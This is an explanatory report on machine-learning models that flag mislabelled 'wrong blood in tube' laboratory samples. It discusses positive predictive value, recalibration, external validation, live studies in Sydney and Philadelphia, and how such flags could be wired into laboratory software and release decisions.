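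The figure of 20% deserves some caution, since it comes from conversations at one hospital. It also seems high if only the direct costs count. Investigating a flag is worthwhile when

PPV > cost of investigating a flag ÷ benefit of catching an error

so a minimum of 20% implies that catching an error is worth only five investigations. Most people would surely make more than five phone calls to prevent a needless transfusion. The clinicians' answer makes more sense as a guess about how many false alarms they could receive before they stopped paying attention. Laboratory staff whose job includes following up flags might tolerate more than a doctor on a busy ward.

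The wording of the alert may matter as well. Graham and Master were still deciding how to express a probability so that clinicians weigh it alongside what they know about the patient. An alert reading "Possible wrong patient, about 1 in 5 of these alerts are real" would be accurate, but a hurried clinician could take it as permission to ignore the alert.

### Models tested on other hospitals' samples

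Graham and Master regard their study as evidence that WBIT detection works in more than one place, because they applied a method developed on adults to a mainly young population. But they trained a new model on their own patients. Their result shows that other hospitals can repeat the method, but not whether a hospital can use a model trained elsewhere without retraining it. Zhou and colleagues' network provides some evidence that this can work, since it was 93% accurate at a second Beijing hospital with a different make of analyser.

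Larger tests of this kind have used tumour markers, substances in the blood that doctors measure to detect some cancers or follow their treatment. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a 2024 study in which Seok and colleagues trained and internally tested models on 397,751 results, then tested them on 215,339 more from three other laboratories. Neural networks and gradient boosting did better than conventional delta checks, but their performance varied by marker and by outside data set.

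Mislabelled samples are hard to detect from tumour markers because a laboratory often has only one or two to compare, healthy people's values are mostly low and alike, and a patient's value can fall steeply when treatment works. In an earlier study, *Machine learning-based delta check method for detecting misidentification errors*, Seok, Choi and colleagues (2023) shuffled 1% of the results for five markers. Their neural network beat the older methods, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.79 to 0.84. If both were 82%, only about 1 flag in 700 would be a real error at a prevalence of 0.03%, so a laboratory could not use the network as an alarm at that setting.

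Performance varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. *Practical delta check limits for tumour markers in different clinical settings* found that, for most markers, the right delta-check limits differed significantly between patient groups. One type of limit, based on how much a marker normally varies within a person, would have sent anything from 0.8% to 35.3% of samples for further checks. A model trained mostly on people having routine health checks could easily raise too many alarms in a cancer hospital.

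The latest external test of a WBIT model in Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad's review, which covers literature to August 2026, is by Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues in Spain. Unlike most groups, they had a collection of real WBIT errors. Of the 432 cases in their main data set, a quarter were real errors, a quarter were simulated errors, and half were correct. Their model used gradient boosting on the changes in 16 routine blood count and chemistry measurements.

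Researchers tested the model on two outside groups of 800 and 460 cases. Errors made up 5% of the cases, and half of these errors were real and half simulated. The AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 throughout. After recalibration, sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity was 98% to 99%.

An error rate of 5% is far more realistic than 50%, but still more than 160 times Farrell's estimate. The table shows what the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity imply at each error rate.

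| Per 100,000 samples | 5% errors | 0.03% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 4,500 | 27 |
| False alarms at 99% specificity | 950 | 1,000 |
| False alarms at 98% specificity | 1,900 | 1,999 |
| PPV | 70% to 83% | 1.3% to 2.6% |

Nearly all the samples are correctly labelled in both columns, so the number of false alarms hardly changes. But at the realistic error rate there are almost no mislabelled samples to catch, so the share of the model's flags that are correct falls from about 75% to at most 3%.

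A study of this size could not have shown that a model is good enough for routine use, however well the model did. The larger outside group had 760 correctly labelled cases. Even if a model raised no false alarms among them, its real false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.4% (3 ÷ 760, the usual rule of thumb for a 95% limit). At a prevalence of 0.03%, that would mean a PPV of only 7%. Ruling out a PPV below 20% would take about 2,500 correctly labelled samples with no false alarms, or more if there were any. Correctly labelled samples are easier to collect than real errors, so researchers could test many thousands of them alongside a few dozen errors.

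The real errors are the study's most valuable feature because they are mistakes hospital staff made in practice. But somebody must have noticed them, so they were probably easier to spot than the average error. The simulated half partly makes up for this, because random swaps include pairs of patients with similar blood.

Models for other laboratory errors have sometimes been less accurate outside the hospitals where they were developed. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* describes a program that detects samples contaminated with fluid from a drip. The program's specificity was 99.3% at first and 98.0% at an outside hospital, which means the false alarm rate nearly tripled, from 0.7% to 2.0%.

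*임상화학검사 불필요 재검 판변을 위한 인공지능 모델 개발 및 다기관 외부 검증* (김, 2026), a Korean conference report, describes a larger drop in accuracy for a model that decides which chemistry tests a laboratory needs to repeat. The model was 92.5% accurate on data from Asan Medical Center, where the researchers developed it, and 76.8% accurate at an outside hospital. Deciding whether to repeat a test is different from suspecting a mix-up, and may depend more on local habits. Even so, a laboratory would be unwise to install any of these models without first testing it on its own samples.

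### What recalibration does

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the samples it scores at 30% are mislabelled. Models trained on balanced data are poorly calibrated in a hospital because their scores are far too high. Recalibration converts their scores into probabilities that are accurate for the hospital where they are used.

The simplest version corrects only for the error rate:

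corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds of an error ÷ odds of an error in training)

The odds of an error are 1 to 1 in balanced training data and 1 to 3,332 at a prevalence of 0.03%. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which the correction reduces to 99 to 3,332, a probability of about 3%. A sample needs a score of about 0.9988 to reach a corrected probability of 20%. This explains why Graham's team had to raise its threshold above 0.99 before the flags became useful.

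Flags also differ in strength. In the Philadelphia test, samples scoring above 0.99 had a PPV of almost 9%, but a sample scoring exactly 0.99 would have had only about a 3% chance of being mislabelled. The average was higher because many flagged samples scored closer to 1. A laboratory that sets its threshold by the average PPV should expect its weakest flags to be much less reliable than that average.

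Another version of recalibration also corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. Researchers collect samples whose true status they know and fit two numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

Changing *a* shifts all the scores up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or brings them closer together. In a new hospital, *b* often has to be below 1 because the model relies too heavily on patterns specific to the old one.

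Neither version changes the order of the samples as long as *b* is positive, so the AUC stays the same and the model is no better at telling errors from correct samples. If the laboratory keeps flagging everything above 50%, lower scores mean fewer flags, as raising the threshold would. This fits the findings of Tortosa-Carreres and colleagues, whose recalibrated model raised fewer false alarms and missed slightly more errors.

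Recalibrated scores are accurate only for the error rate assumed in the recalibration. If the Spanish model's scores are now calibrated for groups in which 5% of cases are errors, a score of 50% would mean a probability of about 0.6% in a laboratory where 0.03% are. A laboratory that wants to recalibrate for its own error rate has to estimate it, because nobody knows the true rate. It is probably best to calculate the PPV for several plausible rates and choose a threshold that gives a manageable number of flags per day at all of them.

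### Patients and samples that cause trouble

**No recent earlier sample.** Graham's team included only hospital inpatients with another blood count in the previous seven days. He considers this a mild restriction on a ward, where patients have frequent tests, and thinks errors are more likely there than at an office visit. But in the German data, only 56% of the samples that Sürmeli and colleagues kept came within a week of the patient's previous one, so a seven-day limit would have excluded nearly half of them. New arrivals in an emergency department often have no earlier result, and staff there may be in the greatest hurry when they take blood.

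A transfusion mixes donors' red cells with the patient's own. For example, if a patient with iron deficiency has an MCV of 72 fL, and two units from donors with ordinary red cells raise the haemoglobin from 70 to 90 g/L, the MCV would rise by about 3 fL overnight, when it normally changes by about 1 fL or less. RDW rises too, because the blood now contains both small and normal cells. MCV and RDW are the model's two best clues to identity, so the sample looks as if it came from somebody else.

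Sürmeli and colleagues excluded samples from recently transfused patients for this reason, and they know of only one other study that treated such patients separately. Exclusion reduces false alarms but leaves out many patients in intensive care and on cancer wards, who have blood taken often. The researchers suggest giving models the date and type of each transfusion instead. A model could then learn not to flag a change towards normal red cells after a transfusion, while still flagging a change in the opposite direction.

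**Contaminated samples.** *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* used machine learning on sets of three blood counts from inpatients at two institutions, and estimated that about 2% of the sets contained a sample diluted by drip fluid. That would make contamination more than 60 times as common as WBIT errors at Farrell's rate. If a WBIT model wrongly flagged 5% of contaminated samples, it would add 100 false alarms per 100,000 samples, as many as the Philadelphia model raised in total at its highest useful threshold.

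These flags would lower the model's PPV, but following them up would not waste staff time. The study also found that 6% to 9% of the inpatient transfusions it could assess were potentially unnecessary and followed a contaminated blood count. A laboratory evaluating a model should therefore record contamination separately from false alarms.

**Newborns.** A baby's blood changes quickly after birth. Smaller red cells gradually replace the large ones made in the womb, and haemoglobin falls for several weeks. Graham says that blood counts in infants, especially those a few days old, can fluctuate a lot, which is why his team kept the maximum gap between samples short. His hospital's model worked well overall, but the youngest babies are a small share of its patients, so their false alarm rate could be much higher without changing the average much. Hospitals should check the results for newborns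 separately before using a model to flag their samples.

**Fast-changing illness.** Heavy bleeding, chemotherapy and kidney failure can change blood results more in a day than swapping two similar patients' samples would. Dialysis is a particular problem for a model that uses chemistry results, because urea and creatinine fall during each session and rise again before the next. A patient who has dialysis three times a week could trigger a false alarm each time. Staff would soon learn to dismiss that patient's flags, and might dismiss a real one too.

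Hospitals differ in which measurements they include in a blood count. In the German study, six measurements worked as well as nine. Sürmeli and colleagues point out that a model could therefore leave out the other three and cover more patients. Gradient boosting can work with missing measurements, but it then has less information, so its accuracy on incomplete blood counts needs to be tested separately.

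**A different analyser.** Two analysers can give slightly different results for the same blood. Suppose a laboratory's new analyser reads MCV 2 fL higher than the old one. The switch will add 2 fL to the apparent change in each patient's next result. If MCV usually changes with a standard deviation of 1 fL, a delta check set at 3 fL would hold about 0.3% of correctly labelled samples before the switch and 16% after it. A model that combines several measurements might be less affected, or more affected if several of them shifted at once.

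For a model that uses only the differences between a patient's consecutive results, the problem ends once each patient has had a test on the new machine. A model that also uses the raw values could go on making mistakes. In a laboratory that runs two mismatched analysers side by side, the problem persists because a patient's consecutive samples may go to different machines.

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list calibration and new batches of reagent as further sources of such shifts. They recommend stress testing, in which a laboratory deliberately changes the input data, for example by adding a bias or deleting values, and measures the effect on the model. They cite Yesil and colleagues, who added 26 plausible combinations of bias to the measurements used by a model that predicts sepsis. The model's performance changed to varying degrees, but none of the AUC differences they compared was statistically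 significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the AUC is the wrong measure for a WBIT model, where a tiny loss of specificity can double the false alarms. Shifts can also build up slowly after installation, so a single stress test does not replace later monitoring.

### Learning the wrong thing

A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to its task, which is called shortcut learning. A recent example comes from a different blood test. Se-eun Koo and Soo-Youn Lee of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul studied plasma metanephrines, substances the body makes from stress hormones. High levels can be a sign of rare tumours in or near the adrenal glands, but many people without a tumour also have slightly raised levels. Among 20,516 adults tested, 719 had a tumour, and about 5,000 of the others had raised levels that could have led to a false alarm.

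Koo and Lee trained models to combine the metanephrine results with information from the medical record, such as kidney tests, medicines and other diseases. The models seemed to make the test much more accurate. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) reports that the researchers became suspicious while trying out a prototype app, after they had submitted their findings to its annual meeting. Further analysis showed that much of the improvement came from which values were missing. Doctors order certain follow-up tests when they already suspect a tumour, so the models could predict a tumour from whether those tests had been done.

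Such a model is useless to the doctor who ordered the tests, because it detects that somebody already suspects a tumour, which the doctor knows. Testing it on held-out patients from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, because doctors there order tests for those patients in the same way as for the patients the model was trained on. Koo recommends testing models at other hospitals and checking specifically for shortcuts.

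Simulated WBIT errors could create a similar shortcut. Suppose Patient A's doctors always order a blood count with a breakdown of the white cells, and Patient B's doctors order one without. If a program replaces A's current results with B's, the breakdown disappears. A model that can handle missing values may learn that a change in the set of tests means an error, which would raise its score on simulated data. In a real mix-up, the laboratory runs the tests ordered for the name on the label, whoever's blood is in the tube, so the set of tests would not change and the model could not use this clue.

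Researchers can prevent this by swapping results only between samples with the same set of tests, or by deleting any result that only one of the two samples has. They can also check an existing model by giving it only the pattern of missing values. If the model still separates simulated errors from correct samples better than chance, part of its published accuracy will not carry over to real samples.

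## Use on live patient samples

In the tests described so far, researchers knew which samples were errors because they had introduced the errors themselves or because hospital staff had already noticed them. Errors in live samples aren't known in advance, so a study needs a way to check whether a flagged tube holds the wrong patient's blood.

Rosenbaum and Baron's support vector machine did well on simulated swaps in 2018. Lorde and colleagues report that the two also ran their model on their laboratory's chemistry results in real time. It flagged 217 samples, and they read the medical records of 23 of the patients. In most of these cases, something about the patient, such as dialysis, could explain the change in results. Rosenbaum and Baron still thought the model useful because it would give staff fewer samples to review than their standard delta checks did. But medical records do little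 to show whether a sample was mislabelled. Dialysis can explain a fall in creatinine, yet the tube could still hold someone else's blood. If the records don't explain the change, the reviewer can still only suspect a mislabelled sample.

Farrell's team in Sydney tested the blood itself.

### Five samples a week

Farrell and five colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on a data set of 135,128 current and previous blood counts, half of them with simulated errors. On retrospective data it had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 99.6%. *An extreme gradient boosting model for the routine detection of wrong blood* (Lancaster, 2023) describes the version the team released to other researchers. The model uses the patient's age and sex, twelve measurements from the current blood count, the same twelve from a count taken up to six days earlier, and the change in each measurement.

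Over 22 weeks, the team ran the model on 38,187 new blood counts from a public hospital laboratory. These results had already passed the laboratory's routine checks, so any error the model found was one those checks had missed. At the end of each week, the team tested the blood groups of the five highest-scoring samples from that week's roughly 1,700. Testing a fixed number kept the extra work predictable and meant the team did not have to choose a score threshold in advance, which is hard without knowing how common errors are.

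Of the 110 samples tested, 12 were WBIT errors, a PPV of 10.9%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 6% to 18%. Still, 110 randomly chosen samples would probably have contained no errors. Even at 3.17 hidden errors per 1,000 samples, the highest estimate mentioned so far, they would have contained an average of about 0.35 errors.

Twelve errors in 38,187 samples is 0.031%, which rounds to the 0.03% that Farrell gives as the real-world rate. He may have taken his figure from this study. If so, the figure is a minimum, because it leaves out errors that routine checks caught and any in samples that the model ranked too low for testing.

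### What a blood group can prove

*Pre post analytical errors in hematology* (2019) notes that a change in a patient's blood group can reveal an error before the laboratory issues the result. The tube for a blood count can also be used for blood grouping because it still contains red cells after the count. A technician mixes some of them with antibodies against the A and B antigens (markers on the cell surface) and checks whether the cells clump.

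Farrell's team tested both the current tube and the previous one. Different groups almost certainly mean two people's blood.

Different people often share an ABO group, so ABO typing alone misses many mix-ups. The team therefore also did extended phenotyping, which tests for other inherited antigens on the red cells. The table shows how quickly this improves detection, using approximate antigen frequencies for people of European descent and a typical set of antigens, which may differ from the Sydney team's.

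| Antigens tested | Chance that two unrelated people match on this test | Chance that they match on all tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| ABO | 40% | 40% |
| RhD (positive or negative) | 75% | 30% |
| Kell | 84% | 25% |
| Duffy | 38% | 10% |
| Kidd | 37% | 4% |

ABO testing alone would probably have revealed only about seven of the twelve errors the team found. All five tests together would miss only about 1 mix-up in 25, so few of the 98 flagged samples that matched are likely to have been errors.

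The method fails for some patients. Identical twins have the same antigens, and siblings match more often than strangers. A recent transfusion can cause a mismatch because the donor's red cells can carry different antigens. A bone-marrow transplant can change the patient's blood group permanently. The Sydney model did not cover transfused patients, so transfusion should have caused little confusion in this study.

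A more practical difficulty is that the laboratory may have thrown the previous tube away. For this reason, Sürmeli and colleagues consider blood-group testing impractical for models that compare two samples. The Sydney model's limit of six days between samples presumably made it easier to find the older tube. But with a weekly review, a tube drawn on the first day might need comparing with one drawn six days earlier, so the laboratory would have to keep tubes for almost two weeks. If the model flagged samples immediately, six days would be enough.

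The patient's blood group may also be on file from an earlier transfusion sample. Staff can use this record in place of the missing tube, or to help identify which tube is mislabelled when the two differ. If the recorded group is O and the current tube is group A, the current tube is probably the mislabelled one. Without a record, staff need a fresh sample from the patient.

Sürmeli and colleagues list other ways to check a flag, all weaker. The doctor may be able to explain a sudden change in the results. The laboratory can look at measurements that the model did not use, but these may come from a different tube with the right blood. The laboratory can also run a new sample from the patient through the model, but the model may repeat its mistake. Sürmeli and colleagues conclude that researchers should report error rates with upper and lower bounds. For blood groups, the bounds are easy to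 calculate. If ABO alone showed 12 mismatches, there would be at least 12 errors and an estimated 20, since two in five mix-ups would match by chance. With the five tests in the table, the estimate would be between 12 and 13.

### Six times the standard procedures

Farrell said in an interview that the model picked up WBIT errors at six times the rate of standard procedures. He does not say there how many errors the standard procedures found, but if the comparison is based on the model's twelve errors, they must have found about two in a comparable number of samples. That is plausible, since two in 22 weeks comes to four or five a year, which agrees with his remark that laboratory staff do well to find a handful.

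The sixfold ratio (twelve to two) is very uncertain, because by the standard calculation the true ratio could be anything from about 1.3 to 55. It is still fairly safe to say that the model found more errors than the usual checks.

The comparison is also uneven because the five samples the model rated most suspicious each week were sent for blood grouping, while staff had to judge samples from the results, the notes and perhaps a phone call. With the same weekly tests, staff might have found more than two errors. On the other hand, the model had harder samples to search, since the usual checks had already removed the errors they could find. The errors found with the model are therefore additional to those found by the usual checks. If both counts come from the same 22 weeks, the laboratory detected about 14 errors with the model's help and would have detected two without it.

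### Two thresholds for immediate flags

A laboratory needs a fixed threshold to decide about each sample as it arrives, because a weekly list of the five highest scores ranks samples that the laboratory has already reported. Farrell's team proposed two thresholds. The first prioritises sensitivity and has a PPV of just over 10%. Farrell expects transfusion departments to prefer it. The second prioritises specificity and might suit a busy haematology laboratory. It flags 4 samples in 10,000, has a PPV of 60% and catches three quarters of the errors that the first catches.

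These figures fit the study's results. Four flags per 10,000 samples comes to about 15 flags in 38,187 samples. Sixty percent of 15 is nine errors, which is three quarters of twelve. The last row of the table shows what the laboratory gains from the extra tests.

| | Flags | WBIT errors | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest scores each week | 110 | 12 | 98 | 10.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 15 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
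| Flagged by the weekly method only | 95 | 3 | 92 | 3.2% |

The 15 highest-scoring samples contained nine errors, and the other 95 contained three. A laboratory that already uses the stricter threshold would have to test about 32 more pairs of tubes to find each additional error. That may be worthwhile in a transfusion department, where one missed error can kill a patient and staff already do this kind of test routinely. The stricter threshold leads to less than one investigation a week, and its PPV is well above the 20% that clinicians in Philadelphia asked for.

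Both PPVs are uncertain. For nine errors among 15 flags, the 95% confidence interval is 32% to 84%. The team also chose the thresholds after seeing which samples were errors, which tends to make the thresholds' performance look better than it is. Farrell says the thresholds need checking on more data.

The study also cannot show exactly how many flags the first threshold would produce, because in a week with many suspicious samples, the sixth or seventh could have scored above it without being tested. This matters less for the second threshold, which would have produced 15 flags in 22 weeks, so six in a single week would be unusual.

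### Errors that nobody looked for

The team did not test the blood groups of the other 38,077 samples. Some were probably errors too, and without knowing how many, nobody can calculate the model's sensitivity in live use. The 96.8% figure comes from simulated errors. The first threshold is meant to favour sensitivity, but "three quarters of the errors" refers only to the errors the team found.

The model may have missed a few errors. Errors became rarer further down the list, but the lower-scoring 95 of the tested samples still included three. The chance of an error does not drop suddenly between the fifth sample on the week's list and the sixth, so the next few hundred samples may well have included one or two more.

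*How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* describes a pilot study that looked for hidden errors without a model. The researchers blood-typed two or more blood-count samples labelled with the same patient's name and checked whether the types matched. They found the rate of 3.17 per 1,000 that Sürmeli and colleagues cite. At that rate, Farrell's samples would have included 121 hidden errors, and his model would have found a tenth of them.

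The low PPV makes this unlikely. 121 hidden errors would average between five and six a week. If the model separated real errors as well as simulated ones, about five errors would have scored above its usual threshold each week, along with about seven correctly labelled samples. The five highest scores should then have included at least two errors in an average week, or nearly 50 over the study. The team found 12. Either hidden errors were much rarer in Sydney than in the pilot study, or real errors are much harder to detect than simulated ones. The first explanation seems more likely, because a rate near 0.03% would produce about the number of errors the team found, but the study cannot rule out the second.

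Measuring sensitivity directly would mean blood grouping a large number of samples. Even if the team had tested 10,000 of the unflagged samples at random and found no errors, there could still have been about 11 errors among all the unflagged samples. The result would therefore show only that the model catches at least half of the errors. It would be more efficient to test many samples just below the threshold, where most missed errors should be, and a smaller random selection of the rest.

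Because the flags came after the laboratory had reported the results, the study also provides no evidence about harm. By the end of the week a doctor could have acted on any of the twelve wrong results. An immediate flag might have prevented that, but only if somebody had followed it up in time.

The study took place in one laboratory, which also supplied the training data. Farrell suggests that in another laboratory the model might work unchanged, need retraining on local results, or need both retraining and retuning. Retuning means testing different settings for the learning process, such as the number and depth of trees. Retraining, with or without retuning, requires a data set of simulated errors and someone who can use it, which many hospital laboratories lack.

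### Philadelphia before and after barcode scanning

The Philadelphia team checked its model against live data in a different way. Several years earlier, its hospital had introduced positive patient identification, which other hospitals had found reduces WBIT errors. Graham and Master therefore applied the model to old blood counts from before and after the change. If the model detects mix-ups, it should flag fewer of the later samples.

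The model's predicted error rate fell after scanning was introduced. Before scanning, the rate was roughly that in the literature, which Graham gives as about 1 in 3,500. In the first analysis, the model predicted no errors after scanning, but the team had few samples from this period because it had used much of its recent data to build the model. With more data, the model predicted some errors after scanning, but still at a clearly lower rate than before. Master describes the difference as clinically and statistically significant.

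This is good evidence because scanning affects whose blood goes into which tube, not the patients themselves. Bleeding, chemotherapy and the rapid changes in a newborn's blood are just as common after a hospital buys scanners. If the model detected only these, the number of flags would have stayed the same.

The size of the fall gives a minimum for the PPV. In an invented example, a model flags 30 samples per 100,000 before scanning and 10 afterwards, and the number of false alarms does not change. There can be at most 10 false alarms in either period, so at least 20 of the original 30 flags were real errors. The team probably used a stricter threshold for this analysis than the one in Graham's talk, because that one raised about 1 false alarm per 1,000 samples, more than three times the rate of all the errors the model predicted before scanning.

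But the argument works only if the number of false alarms stayed the same. A new analyser, a different mix of patients or a new habit of ordering blood counts more often could have changed it. The training data are a particular worry. If the team trained the model mostly on recent samples, it learned what normal changes look like with recent equipment and patients. It might then raise more false alarms on older samples, so flags would fall after scanning even if mix-ups had not.

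The hospital could test this by comparing wards that started scanning at different times. If flags fell on each ward when it got its scanners, a change in analysers or training data would be a poor explanation. The evidence would still be indirect, because a fall in the number of flags cannot confirm that any particular sample was mislabelled. The Philadelphia team had no confirmed errors, whereas Farrell's team in Sydney used blood groups to identify twelve mislabelled tubes. Farrell's team had no comparison over time, so the two studies complement each other fairly well.

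Master wants a model even in hospitals with scanners, because a single error can do great harm. He also thinks a model would be a cost-effective interim safeguard for health systems that cannot yet afford full barcode identification.

### How far deployment has gone

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published account of a laboratory routinely using a machine-learning model to stop WBIT errors before it releases results. Rosenbaum and Baron ran theirs in real time, but as an experiment. Farrell's study used live samples but flagged them too late. Lorde and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most machine-learning models for detecting laboratory errors had never run on real-time patient data, and most studies of WBIT models published since then have also been retrospective.

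In early 2025, Master said that moving the Philadelphia model into the clinical workflow was still a work in progress, and he hoped to report on it after another year. In the summary of his 2024 conference talk, Graham writes that the team "developed and deployed" the model, which could suggest that it was already in clinical use. In the talk itself, he describes clinical use as something to work on over the following months. The two statements are compatible if "deployed" is used as in data science, where it can mean only that a finished model was put on a server where other programs can send it requests.

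Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), the Spanish group with the collection of real errors, work at Hospital La Fe in Valencia. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for accurate detection* concludes that their model has strong potential for use in clinical workflows, but their published results are all retrospective. The paper also thanks two colleagues for technical work on a clinical decision support system, so the hospital seems to be building a system to run the model.

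Laboratories cannot readily buy such a model either. Commercial products for preventing mix-ups, such as Haemonetics' BloodTrack Tx and Iatric Systems' MobiLab, use barcodes to check the patient's identity at the bedside or track the tube through the laboratory. In 2025, none of the leading products used machine learning for these tasks. A few other laboratory products do use it, including one that looks for unnecessary test orders.

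The preference for barcodes is understandable. A scanner checks whether two numbers match, and when it fails the reason is usually obvious. It also prevents the error, while a model can only infer afterwards that one has probably happened. A vendor selling a model would have to show that it works on each customer's patients and analysers, and keep checking that it does. But a model can detect mix-ups that a barcode system misses because somebody has worked around it, so a hospital could reasonably want both.

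### Connecting a model to the laboratory's software

The released Sydney model runs from a short script in R, a programming language for statistics. Somebody exports the blood counts from the laboratory's database, runs the script and reads the list of probabilities. This is good enough for a weekly review. To flag samples immediately, several systems would have to exchange data without anyone's help:

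1. When the analyser finishes a blood count, the middleware or laboratory information system tells the model that a new result is ready.
2. The model receives the new result, the patient's previous one, and the age and sex. If it excludes transfused patients, it also needs data from the blood bank, which may use separate software.
3. The middleware waits for the model's answer before autoverification releases the result.
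4. If the score is above the threshold, the software holds the result and alerts somebody, either in the laboratory or through the electronic medical record.

Each of these connections may involve a different supplier. Graham explains that in Philadelphia the model runs on the hospital's own server, while the middleware and the medical record are separate systems. The third step changes how results leave the laboratory, because autoverification would depend on another computer responding promptly. It helps that the team works with other groups that have already built some of the infrastructure for real-time data. When Farrell asked his IT department about running the model in real time, it said the work would be very time-consuming and costly. That weakens Master's argument that models are a cheap alternative to barcode scanning, at least for a hospital that has to build all the connections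 itself.

Even after the systems can exchange data, small differences between laboratories can make the results wrong. The Sydney model uses haemoglobin in grams per litre, but the German hospital in Sürmeli and colleagues' study records it in grams per decilitre, so a value of 124 in Sydney would be 12.4 there. Without conversion, a fall of 12 g/L would be entered as a fall of 1.2, and the model would treat a large change as a trivial one. The software would not report an error, because 12.4 is a valid number.

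Missing measurements are harder to deal with. The Sydney model uses lymphocytes, eosinophils and two measurements of platelet size, none of which are part of the German hospital's basic blood count. Lancaster suggests filling any gap with the average from the training data before calculating the changes. If a measurement is missing from both samples, both get the same average and the change is zero, so the model may treat the measurement as stable. If it is missing from only one, the calculated change is the difference between a real value and an average, not a measured change. A model trained on data with similar gaps may learn to allow for this, but a laboratory with different gaps should test the effect first.

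The Valencia model combines blood counts with chemistry tests, which usually run on different analysers and finish at different times. The laboratory would have to delay releasing the blood count until the chemistry results arrived, or release it and risk discovering a mix-up later.

Farrell wants suppliers of middleware and laboratory information systems to build modules that laboratories can plug a model into. Each supplier would then build the connections once for all its customers, and researchers could test models in many hospitals without a separate IT project in each. Lorde and colleagues expect commercial systems to gain such features.

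In the meantime, a laboratory could try the simple decision tree from Farrell and Giannoutsos's blood-count study. The tree uses only the percentage changes in MCV, RDW, MCH and the variation in platelet size, so the laboratory could enter it into its existing software as ordinary rules. However, it would have to accept many more false alarms. The tree had the highest specificity of the eight models in that study, 98.9%, but would still have raised about 420 false alarms on the samples from Farrell's 22 weeks, compared with 98 from the weekly list and six at the stricter threshold.

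## What people must do when a sample is flagged, and when none is

Once a model can score every new blood count, the laboratory has to decide what happens when the model flags a sample. The flag could add a note to a reviewer's screen, block the result, or cancel the sample. This choice determines how much harm a false alarm does and whether anyone can correct a mistake in time.

### Four ways to divide the work

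| Arrangement | Cost of a false flag | What happens to an error the model misses | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises and staff decide | A few minutes of reading, and sometimes a needless hold | Staff may notice it, but only if they read the result | The reviewer, before release |
| The model flags and staff must investigate | A blood-group test and a phone call | It stays in the record | The laboratory, often by correcting a report |
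| The model holds the result until staff clear it | The same work, plus a delay for the patient | Autoverification releases it | The person who clears the hold |
| The model rejects the sample | A second needle and a longer delay | Autoverification releases it | Nobody, unless the laboratory keeps the tube |

In Farrell's test of the advisory arrangement, staff who could overrule the model did worse than the model alone. Advice also has no effect on samples that nobody reviews. In a laboratory where software releases nine in ten blood counts, staff would not see most of the advice.

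The best evidence for compulsory investigation comes from kidney stone analysis. *Artificial Intelligence for Kidney Stone Spectra Analysis* (Day, Erdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes a year of quality checks at the Mayo Clinic. A technologist there works out what a stone is made of from its infrared spectrum, and a second technologist checks the entry before release. For the study, a set of algorithms analysed the same spectra after the results had gone out. Twice a week the program listed the stones for which its result differed from the report, and a qualified technologist reviewed them. The results differed for about 8,100 of 81,517 stones, and 62 of those reports proved to be wrong. The laboratory corrected reports at nearly eight times the previous year's rate.

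That is one error for every 130 disagreements, far below the 20% yield that clinicians in Philadelphia wanted from a WBIT alert. The technologists apparently kept reviewing the disagreements for the whole year, probably in part because the work was scheduled and they could settle a disagreement by looking at a spectrum, without interrupting a nurse. The study only compares one year with the year before, but the laboratory traced each of the 62 errors to the program's lists, so some other change is unlikely to explain the difference.

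No published study appears to have let a WBIT model reject samples by itself. Robots already sort blood tubes, but that is an easier task. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe one robot, tested by Şişman and colleagues, that detected every tube with a planted fault in 5,000 sorting trials. The researchers had defined those faults in advance, whereas a WBIT flag is only a probability. If the Sydney laboratory had rejected its five highest-scoring samples each week, the model would have stopped 12 errors, but 98 patients would have given blood again unnecessarily. At the stricter threshold, it would have stopped nine errors and six patients would have given blood again unnecessarily, which sounds acceptable.

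Automatic rejection has a worse fault than the extra blood draws it causes. A new sample corrects the record of the patient named on the label, but nobody then looks for the patient whose blood was in the tube.

A hold is easier to undo than an automatic rejection or release. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad argue that software that rejects or releases results by itself needs stronger testing and safeguards than software that only advises, especially if its mistakes are hard to notice or reverse. The most defensible arrangement therefore seems to be a hold that staff can clear with new information, such as a blood group, but not by rereading the same numbers. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has compared the four arrangements in a working laboratory.

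### Wrong releases and wrong holds

A system that holds results can release a result it should have held or hold one it should have released. The published figures often make it hard to tell how frequently each error occurs.

Zhu and colleagues developed a verification system for a biochemistry laboratory from 6,382 reports with 38 chemistry measurements. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, it passed 88.14% of reports in a double-blind test, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and the median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. A false negative here is presumably a report that the system passed and should have held. Without knowing what the 0.62% is a share of, it is impossible to say how many there were. For 10,000 reports, of which the system would pass 8,814, the possibilities are:

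| If 0.62% is a share of | Wrong releases |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 reports | 62 |
| The 8,814 released reports | 55 |
| The reports that needed holding, supposing there were 500 | 3 |

The review gives no rate of wrong holds. The system would hold 1,186 of the 10,000 reports. If 500 reports needed holding, at least 686 of the holds would be unnecessary, and if 1,000 did, at least 186 would be. The median turnaround time doesn't show how long held reports waited, because 88% of reports passed and the median report was one that nobody held. It could fall by 21 minutes even if the held reports waited longer than before.

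*Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* gives the full counts for a different, rule-based verification system. An expert panel judged 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals, and the researchers compared the panel's decisions with those of the original rules and an improved set.

| | Original rules | Improved rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released automatically | 49.5% | 73.9% |
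| Agreement with the panel | 56.2% | 78.3% |
| Wrong holds | 8,997 | 4,119 |
| Wrong releases | 203 | 442 |

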